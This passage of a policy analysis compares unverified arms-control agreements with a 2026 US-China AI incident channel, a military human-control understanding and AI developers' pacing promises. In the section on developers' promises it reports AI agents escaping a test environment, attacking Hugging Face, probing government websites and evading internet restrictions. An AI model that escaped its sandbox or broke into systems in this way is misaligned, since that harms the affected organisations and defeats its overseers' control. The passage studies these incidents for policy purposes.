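Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts that states will not make a closed deal when their intelligence is too weak to support it. They define a deal as a situation in which neither side arms, so the convention does not strictly contradict the theory. But governments signed it, and for years they had what looked like a working agreement. The lack of proven breaches is therefore weak evidence of compliance when breaches would be hard to detect. The same caution applies to the Indian and Pakistani lists of nuclear sites, which no outsider can check.

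Wasil and colleagues conclude that any international AI agreement will probably need effective verification. The Biological Weapons Convention supports this for bans on things that states want and can develop in secret. It gives much less reason to require inspection for a promise to answer a hotline or announce a launch. Later talks on an inspection system for biological weapons failed, and Daley lists disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls among the causes.

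### How the cases compare

The main cases differ in how tempting it is to cheat and how easily the other side can notice. The third column describes the ability to tell whether others are cooperating, which Oye (1985) calls "recognition" in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*. The ratings are judgements, and some rest on only one or two episodes.

| Agreement | Gain from cheating | Visibility of a breach | Precision of the trigger | Standing staff and meetings | Insulation from politics | Outcome |
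|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | High | High for large tests, low for preparations | Clear act, unclear end | Treaty talks only | Poor | Ended after less than three years |
| Hotline, 1963 | None | High | None, since leaders choose when to write | Operators day and night | Good | Leaders used it in 1967 and 1973 |
| Accident notices, 1971 | Some, if the accident is embarrassing | Low | Low, since the sender judges the risk | No office of its own | Unclear | Moscow hid the 1983 false alarm |
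| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Low | High | Fair, with named acts but no distances | Yearly meeting | Good in the 1980s, weaker later | Fewer incidents, by American accounts |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | High in Soviet eyes | Very low | Low, since purpose matters | Review conferences | Fair | Secret Soviet programme |
| Prevention of Nuclear War, 1973 | High in a crisis | Open to dispute | Low | None | Poor | Both sides withheld vital information in October 1973 |
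| US–Soviet launch notices, 1988 | Very low | High | High, with a 24-hour deadline | Centres open day and night | Good | Still working in 2026 |
| India–Pakistan non-attack agreement, 1988 | Low, because of retaliation | High for attacks, low for missing sites | High, with a fixed date for lists | None | Good | 35 exchanges and no known attack |
| Presidential initiatives, 1991–92 | Low at the time | Low for warheads | Fair, with named types but no agreed totals | None | Poor | Large withdrawals, disputed compliance |
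| US–China maritime talks, 1998 | Low, with few duties to break | High for a missed meeting | Low | Yearly meeting | Poor | No help in the 2001 crisis |

In two pairs of cases, the more specific agreement worked better. The United States and the Soviet Union made notice agreements in both 1971 and 1988, but only the 1988 agreement had a definite trigger, a deadline and an office to send the messages. The US Navy met yearly with both the Soviet and the Chinese navies, but only the Soviet agreement contained rules that the officers could discuss and enforce. Politics explains part of the difference in results, since Reagan and Gorbachev were on good terms in 1988.

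Staff and meetings can't make up for a strong temptation to cheat. American, British and Soviet diplomats met constantly in Geneva during the test moratorium, and the Biological Weapons Convention had its review conferences. Nor does every successful agreement have all five features. India and Pakistan have no joint body and still exchange their lists every January. The cases suggest that an agreement without inspection is most likely to hold under the following conditions:

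- Neither party gains much by breaking the promise while the other keeps it, and a single breach does not bring a lasting advantage.
- The other party can detect a breach by its own means, and can respond before the breach has done its harm.
- The text names an event and a deadline, so that nobody has to decide in a crisis whether the duty applies.
- Named people run the channel every day or meet on fixed dates, and can take up complaints in private.
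- Those people deal with a narrow practical subject and have their own reasons to continue when their governments quarrel.

The first two conditions matter most for promises of restraint. The other three matter more for notices and consultation, where the parties usually have little reason to cheat but may forget, hesitate or misunderstand each other.

### Whether states promise only what they would do anyway

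An agreement can meet all these conditions and still change nothing. Downs and colleagues argue in their 1996 article that states usually comply with treaties because they choose treaties that require little of them. They compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes because it has switched to easier music. Someone who counted only the mistakes would wrongly conclude that rehearsals were useless.

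They were answering scholars they call the managerial school, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes. These scholars had found that states generally keep their agreements with little enforcement, and that most breaches come from unclear texts, limited capacity or changed circumstances. They therefore recommended better ways of settling disputes, technical help, more openness and little use of punishment.

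Downs and colleagues measure a treaty by its depth, which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties need stronger punishments because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. In their trade example, two countries begin with tariffs of 100 per cent. Two periods of punishment are enough to support a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent, but even permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

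Downs and colleagues find little depth in most Cold War arms control. The first SALT agreement froze the number of American land-based missile launchers when the United States was building no more. The second would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. They accept that the INF Treaty and START I went further but are unsure how much further, because the Soviet Union was changing so quickly that nobody can say what it would have built without the treaties.

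Several agreements without inspection are open to the same objection. The Soviet military was already moving tactical weapons out of the republics before Bush's initiative in 1991. India and Pakistan had not attacked each other's nuclear plants before they promised not to. Fearon gives another reason to expect this pattern. States that see no way to enforce an agreement have little reason to negotiate seriously, so the hardest cases may never produce an agreement to break.

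According to Downs's *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, the managerial school replies that formal enforcement provisions hardly matter, since few compliance problems arise and states rarely use sanctions to deal with them. This does not answer the objection, because shallow treaties would produce the same record. The Incidents at Sea Agreement is better evidence for the school. By Lehman's account, the Soviet navy stopped particular kinds of harassment after American officers complained about them. No treaty body punished anyone, but each navy could harass the other in return, and Downs and colleagues count such informal retaliation as enforcement.

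A stronger reply is that shallow agreements can still help parties that already want to cooperate, as in an assurance game. Downs and colleagues direct their argument at treaties that reduce harmful behaviour, such as arming or raising tariffs, and do not object to shallow treaties in themselves. A launch notice requires very little sacrifice, but without an agreed form, deadline and address, even a willing government might send it late or to the wrong office. Norway's notice of a rocket launch, for example, never reached Russia's warning crews.

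A promise can also become harder to keep after it is signed. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating depth from the situation at signing or from the trend before it, and admit that both estimates are crude. By either estimate, the Indian and Pakistani exchange of lists would take almost no effort. In January 2002, with both armies massing on the border, handing over a list probably took more political effort than the drafters had foreseen. It was still a small act, and it does not show that either government would have given up an attack it wanted to make.

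### Why nobody can count the wars avoided

It is hard to show that these agreements prevented wars, which would be the best evidence for them, because a war that did not happen leaves no record of what stopped it. Fear of retaliation, good judgement by people such as Petrov, and luck also helped prevent war. Governments hide their narrow escapes, so historians learn of some only decades later and perhaps never learn of others.

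Even a long peace is only weak evidence that an agreement worked. Suppose two rivals have a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war each year, and an agreement would halve it. Their chance of avoiding war for fifty years would be about 61 per cent without the agreement and 78 per cent with it. The agreement would be very valuable, but peace would be the likelier result either way.

Comparing nuclear rivals that have agreements with those that don't is little better, because there are few of them and they don't sign agreements at random. Some sign because relations are already improving, which makes the agreement look more effective than it is. Others sign because a crisis has frightened them, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after the Cuban missile crisis, and later trouble between them can make the agreement look useless.

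Researchers can observe smaller effects, such as whether a notice arrived on time, whether a navy changed a practice after a complaint, and how long a government took to explain an accident. For example, records show that India was publicly silent for two days in March 2022 and that Armitage sent a message to Moscow on 11 September 2001. Such records can show whether a channel carried useful information, but not what the other government would have done without it.

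## The United States and China: human control and the AI incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Two months later, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, their presidents agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The channel resembles the hotlines and launch notices that rivals have kept up for decades without inspection. The agreement on military decisions is a promise of restraint, and neither government can easily see whether the other is keeping it.

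### From Woodside to Geneva

The talks go back to November 2023, when President Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in Woodside, California. The Los Angeles Times reports that Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced that the two governments needed an emergency line for AI. They authorised a diplomatic effort that would begin in Switzerland the next year.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In *Talks open window for cooperation*, Xu and Yang (2024) reported for the state newspaper China Daily that both sides called the talks "constructive". Four people who attended gave the Los Angeles Times a much gloomier account. The large American delegation had come to discuss AI systems that escape human control. The Chinese delegates treated this as an academic worry and soon turned to American export controls, which Beijing saw as an attempt to hold China back.

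Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, offers two explanations. Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". They also expected AI to spread gradually through the Chinese economy, so American talk of extreme risks from the most advanced models seemed abstract to them.

The two delegations also had different purposes. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing treated the dialogue as a way to steady relations, much like earlier climate talks, while Washington treated it as a specialised security matter. Beijing's purpose gave its delegation a natural reason to raise export controls, which were damaging relations.

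Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* blames the choice of delegates. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. They were generalists who had neither the technical capacity to judge advanced models nor authority over them. According to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, Chinese officials still expected a second round after Sullivan visited Beijing in August 2024. The channel lapsed when Trump returned to office.

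### The Lima statement on nuclear weapons

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This promise was narrower than the Los Angeles Times's description of it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Early-warning crews could use AI to sort radar signals, and planners could use it to suggest targets, while a president made the final decision.

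The promise of human control was fairly easy to make because it required little sacrifice. Leaders who let software decide whether to launch nuclear weapons give up their own power, and a software fault could destroy their country. They have good reason to keep the decision themselves whatever their rivals do, unless they fear a first strike so fast that no one would be left to order a response.

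Sullivan thought the statement mattered mainly because it showed that the two governments could agree on something about AI. He urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found them uninterested.

### The revival of talks in May 2026

Their interest grew in the spring of 2026, after the American developer Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, a senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel for AI but had not decided what form it should take.

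Chinese officials were also worried about Mythos, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations by Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Karson and Koh add that Xi had recently named technological loss of control as a concern, and that China's 2025 emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. American warnings about runaway systems were therefore more familiar to Chinese officials than they had been in Geneva.

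After the May summit, Beijing announced a new AI dialogue as a formal outcome, but Washington issued no matching statement, as Asia Society noted some weeks later. Instead, Bessent spoke of coming talks on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state groups, and Trump said the leaders had discussed "guardrails".

### Two texts for one agreement

Bessent pressed for an incident channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The White House released the result in a fact sheet late on 25 September, and China's State Council published its own version the next day.

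ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and State Council passages, which match almost sentence for sentence. Each establishes a dialogue on "risks and benefits", sets a date for the next exchange and announces "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House gave the date as "by November 2026", and the State Council gave it as "in November 2026".

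The main difference is the name of the technology. The White House called it "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term, and announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term. The State Council called it AI throughout the passage. The difference is harmless if both governments mean the same thing. But "superintelligence" usually refers to a system far more capable than any person, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting a fault in an ordinary AI system could use the American wording as an excuse.

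Neither passage defines an incident. The morning after the announcement, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what each government would have to tell the other.

A channel suited both leaders because it put no limits on AI. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. Xi put more stress on keeping AI under human control, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that the dialogue must not drift towards global governance.

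In a 10 November speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent described a somewhat fuller agenda. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. He also wanted both to "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

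### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together against the safety risks of AI and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The Chinese account mentions neither military decisions nor the incident channel. The US government had not published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared the next day.

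Bessent made the military understanding public when he described it to the television channel CNBC on 20 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing it in several ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later he said that no "major military operation" should be launched without a person involved. The first wording would cover a single drone choosing a target, but the other two might not.

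VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, did not find the understanding in any written statement released after the talks. But the leaders could publish an agreed text when they wanted to. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that their declaration with Putin that day reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

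Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, since Xi's public remark about human control is consistent with his account. But China could give a different account without contradicting Xinhua's report. The two governments also have no agreed wording to consult if they later disagree about what "major" means.

Trump announced at a news conference on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

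### Why human control is hard to see from outside

A satellite can't show who or what decided to fire a missile. A drone that picks its own target may look exactly like one flown by a remote pilot. An armed force could also switch between the two by changing the software, so a breach might stay hidden until an accident revealed it.

It is also unclear how much a person must do to be "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations unless their governments define which decisions must stay in human hands. An officer who approved every recommendation within seconds would arguably satisfy Bessent's wording while exercising almost no control.

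Records of who approved each strike could help, but a military could alter them, and a rival would learn from them how that military's command system works. Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict between reassurance and secrecy in arms inspections.

The temptation to cheat is greater than under the Lima statement because, in an air battle or a missile attack, the side that waits for a person to decide may lose ships or aircraft to the side that doesn't. Each military may therefore remove people from the process because it suspects the other already has. An analyst writing for China-US Focus around the time of the 2024 talks expected similar problems with unilateral statements on AI, even if both governments made them, because neither could verify or enforce compliance.

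Confidence-building measures could make the promise more definite, though they would not remove the problem. Liao thinks there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start a war, escalate one or prolong it. If American and Chinese officers worked through such cases together, each side would learn which decisions the other considers major. The China-US Focus article suggests bringing AI into existing talks on arms control and risk reduction between the two countries' security communities.

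Each government could also publish an order listing the decisions that only people may make. The other government could not verify compliance, but the order would give a country's own officers a rule to follow and grounds to object if a superior ignored it.

### What a working channel needs

The channel has better prospects, because a government often gains by explaining an accident that a rival might mistake for an attack. But each September text gives it only one sentence, which leaves out most of what the people running it would need:

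- A trigger, so that officials know which events require a notice. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger is an AI agent, a system that acts on its own, getting into websites in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
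- Technical staff in both capitals, with a quick route to their leaders. Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson says the presidents should hear quickly of any incident that affects nuclear command systems.
- A deadline for the first notice, counted from the time a government learns of an incident. The existing telephone line between the two defence ministries needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, according to Karson and Koh.
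- A duty on AI companies to report serious incidents to their own government.
- Rules that protect sensitive information in the notices.

Triolo's trigger is easier to apply than Chan's, because officials would not have to judge how serious the harm was. That judgement was the weak point of the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. But if the channel carried a notice for every minor intrusion, officials might miss the important ones.

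Karson and Koh propose a definition closer to Chan's. It covers malfunctions, misuse and unexpected behaviour that endanger life or property and require an urgent, large-scale response. They would leave clear attacks by a state to other channels. That exclusion makes sense, but a notice would be most useful in the first hours of an incident, when nobody may know whether a state is behind it.

The reporting duty has no real counterpart in the nuclear agreements, where governments owned the weapons and knew more about them than anyone else. Private companies run the most advanced AI systems, so the American government can't warn China about an accident that a company has kept secret from it. An American executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to let the government test certain models for up to 30 days before release, but this testing is voluntary, and agreeing to it doesn't oblige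 a developer to report accidents.

Triolo thinks both countries must set up domestic incident reporting before they create the channel. Karson and Koh accept that this reporting is underdeveloped in both countries but would start work on the channel anyway, because waiting could take too long. They have the better argument, since governments could begin with the incidents they do hear about. Until companies have to report incidents, though, a lack of messages on the channel would be weak evidence that none had occurred.

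Finding the right staff may be just as hard. Asia Society describes a gap in both countries between the officials who understand advanced models and those with the power to act. In the United States, most of the expertise is at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models under voluntary arrangements with the main developers but can't stop a release. In April 2026, the White House forced out CAISI's new director after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations. In China, several agencies could claim responsibility for advanced models, but none has clear authority to assess their risks.

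In one option Karson and Koh describe, the State Department, which already runs the nuclear risk reduction centre, would run the American end of the channel with technical help from CAISI. China's foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator. They prefer civilian agencies because political quarrels tend to interrupt military contacts first, and they want regular exchanges in quiet times to keep the channel working.

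In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a dialogue with military and civilian groups, with company representatives among the members. They model it on the 1998 maritime agreement, whose meetings have been easy to cancel. But they would also have the two sides agree on definitions and notification procedures, share information routinely, and review each incident afterwards.

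A useful notice would have to explain what an AI system did and how it got in, which could reveal an unrepaired security flaw to a government that may want to exploit it. Asia Society considers cyber operations especially sensitive because of recent revelations about Chinese operations against American infrastructure. Karson and Koh would therefore limit notices to technical facts and exclude intelligence and accusations. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

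### Suspicion on both sides

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips. The new rules also limit remote access, which Chinese companies use to rent computing power in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

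Bessent announced the military understanding and defended the controls in the same interview. A Chinese official who already thought American proposals were a trap would have taken that timing as further evidence. Bessent argued that human involvement had "nothing to do with competition". This is reasonable, since a country can compete for chips and still want people to decide on air strikes, but it may be less convincing to a government that believes its rival wants to keep it weak.

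The American side is just as suspicious. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, told the Los Angeles Times that Washington must be realistic about what to expect from AI diplomacy with China. The newspaper describes a pattern in which Beijing presents itself as the weaker party and wins concessions, as Washington now believes happened when China joined the World Trade Organization.

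The record of earlier hotlines is also discouraging. Karson and Koh report that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after the Hainan collision in 2001. China also left the defence line unused during the crisis over Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan and the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon. The China-US Focus article calls an AI hotline "of questionable value" for this reason. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most that US-China relations can support.

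### The case for a channel between rivals

The best argument for the channel is the risk that one government will mistake an accident for an attack. Scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing warn that the major powers distrust each other so much that one could easily interpret a cyber incident involving AI as deliberate escalation (Tsinghua CISS). They also suggest starting the renewed dialogue with misuse by non-state groups, where neither government gains from the other's ignorance.

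The danger is plausible, because AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems in 2026 without anyone ordering them to. If an American company's agents entered a Chinese government network, Beijing would have to decide whether Washington had sent them. A denial alone would prove little, but Washington could also send a notice naming the company, describing how the agents were getting in and explaining how to shut them out. Chinese engineers could check much of this themselves, which gives such a notice an advantage over most assurances in a nuclear crisis.

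The unanswered calls weaken this case less than they seem to. Chinese citizens had died in 1999 and 2001, and Chinese leaders may have had political reasons not to talk to Washington. A leader doesn't have to answer the telephone for a written technical notice to get through, but someone on duty has to read it and take it seriously, which is why Karson and Koh's routine exchanges matter.

Despite his low expectations, McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful even when tension is high.

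### Whether American restraint would reassure China

Some of China's mistrust comes from the American lead in AI. Many people in the American AI industry believe that the first company to build a system as capable as a person will gain an advantage that keeps growing. A rival government that shares this belief has reason to fear domination, and might respond by racing, stealing models or even attacking data centres. If the United States visibly held back its most advanced AI development, it could ease that fear and give Beijing a reason to show restraint too. Bush's 1991 announcement similarly made it easier for Gorbachev to order deep nuclear cuts.

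The first reactions to calls for restraint were discouraging. When Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, argued in September for slower development, Chinese leaders and state media called his warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States, according to ChinaTechNews. Amodei had also argued that China must not become the dominant AI power, so Chinese readers had some reason to doubt that he meant to reassure them. Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China.

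An American pause would also reassure China less if chip controls kept it from catching up in the meantime. Remler says leading Chinese laboratories openly complain about their shortage of computing power, and some doubt they will ever match their American competitors. Bessent wants American laboratories to keep their lead, which he considers the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A pause that left the lead intact would give Beijing more time but little assurance about what would happen afterwards.

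Washington would have similar trouble recognising Chinese restraint. Chinese companies already focus more on practical applications than on building the most general systems, and most insiders believe this reflects Beijing's real priorities. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, told the Los Angeles Times that Americans in the field still wonder whether this focus is cover for a secret programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere".

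## What AI developers promised in 2026 and what antitrust law allows

While Washington and Beijing were arranging their incident channel, American AI companies promised restraint to the public, the White House and, less directly, each other. For most of these promises, the company itself judges whether it has kept them. The companies also face a legal problem that Washington and Moscow never had, because competitors that agree to slow down may be violating antitrust law.

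### Promises made before September

The oldest promise is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. OpenAI said that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and its example of a trigger is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Outsiders would notice if OpenAI started helping a rival. But OpenAI decides which rivals qualify and how close they are, so it could keep competing without clearly breaking its promise.

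Anthropic's promise had a more practical trigger, because its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it removed that pledge, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy therefore allows it to continue in a close race, when a pause would put it at the greatest disadvantage.

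In June Anthropic said "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same (quoted in Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). It wanted several developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. It also said that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes.

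The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses the June offer as "a pledge that never has to be kept", on the grounds that at least one rival will always refuse. That fairly describes the offer's likely effect, but it doesn't show that the offer was insincere, because even a willing party in an assurance game waits for the others.

The letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, linked to it two months later when he stated the goal of his own plan.

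### The September essay and the replies

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His reasons were that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and that a large group of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment in July. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that about 1,200 agents escaped and that hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

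Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators continuing access to its systems, much like an employee's.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei called some forms of the second "legally challenging" and thought they would need government support. He did not want developers to wait for new laws before working on common standards, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

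His rivals replied quickly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed about pacing and said OpenAI would give outside evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI (also called SpaceXAI), wrote "Dario is right". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

These replies contained weaker promises than the headlines suggested. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators but did not name a training run it would delay or a rate of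 progress it would not exceed.

Embedded evaluators are the closest thing to inspection in any of the companies' promises. Amodei wants them to check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. They could see things no outsider can, such as when a training run begins. However, Anthropic and OpenAI each choose their own evaluators, whereas under the INF Treaty each side inspected the other.

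### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Others at the meeting, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon, did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

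Each signatory undertakes to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls on what its models can do and how they behave, including controls to stop them breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that does the same.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

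None of the four layers concerns the speed of development, so a company could comply fully with the accord and still train its next model sooner than planned. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), suggests that turning these steps into law may make sense later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore pass their audits while holding their models to quite different standards.

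The accord initially had no deadlines. CNA (2026) reported that officials met the six companies on 3 December and the White House announced several deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

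The dates make some failures easy to notice. If a company has named no auditor by January, journalists can ask why. They will find it much harder to learn whether the auditor saw enough or whether the company acted on the auditor's findings, because the reports go to the company's own board.

### The pauses that companies have reported

A company risks little by calling for a slower industry, but it may lose customers or a technical lead if it delays its own work. In these accounts, only OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed training in the name of safety, and in both cases the information comes mainly from the company itself.

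OpenAI announced in August that, after the attack on Hugging Face, it had paused some of its training for two weeks (Kahn, Fortune, 2026). It paused reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model improves by trial and error, for models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August.

In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause, which covered other training and evaluation of its most capable models and running them with access to tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites, while the Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had evaded restrictions on internet access. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

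On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing AI development but again rejected stopping or pausing it as "both infeasible and undesirable". He announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. The delay did not follow a particular incident. It will last at least six weeks, and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend it if safety work has not progressed enough by then.

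Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company leads its nearest rival by three months, a six-week delay uses up half the lead. But according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay, which will recover part of the lost time. Soviet weapon designers also kept working during the test moratorium of 1958–61.

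Anthropic also announced a trial waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company may still use the model for security and safety research once it confirms that internal use is safe. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days after a large advance, which is more than four times as long as Anthropic's.

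Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. American and Russian officials had a similar problem with tactical nuclear weapons in the 1990s, because they had never agreed on a starting number. The 14-day rule is even harder for outsiders to check, because the company decides which research counts as safety work.

In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public in November, Anthropic said it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". This is a partial check on the delay, because a false statement in a prospectus could bring lawsuits and penalties. For that reason, even Tech Trenches believes the company rescheduled something. Investors' lawyers are unlikely to notice if a five-week delay was reported as six, but they make it risky to invent one entirely.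 Because Anthropic had already disclosed the delay, it was not a new sacrifice when Amodei announced it five weeks later.

The two companies also kept selling and releasing products. Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November. Its shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the second essay, although index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons. Neither fact proves that the delay cost the companies nothing, because delaying a training run would mainly affect the products of 2027.

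A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman published a statement. UA.News describes it as a proposal for flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. This is a suggestion for the industry or governments, and OpenAI could support it without delaying any current work. Such limits would also need an agreed way to measure how far a system exceeds human ability.

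| Date | Who made it | To whom | What it requires | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | OpenAI | The public | Stop competing with a suitable rival that is close to AGI, and help it | OpenAI judges the trigger |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | The public | No pause if it lacks a significant lead (replaces an earlier pledge) | Anthropic judges its lead |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Other developers | Slow or pause if they verifiably do too | Nobody yet |
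| August and September 2026 | OpenAI | The public | Pause some training after incidents | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | Anthropic, then OpenAI | The public | Give outside evaluators employee-like access | The evaluators |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies | The White House and the public | Controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Each company's auditor and board |
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic | The public | Delay pretraining to January, and wait 14 days before using a new model to improve the next | Anthropic, and its evaluators if it lets them |

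### Matching steps without a contract

Except for the accord, the companies made these promises in separate public statements. Anthropic announced its commitment on evaluators without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI matched it within a day. The two signed no common text and agreed on no procedure for disputes, and either could withdraw by publishing another statement. These were reciprocal unilateral measures, like those Bush and Gorbachev announced in 1991.

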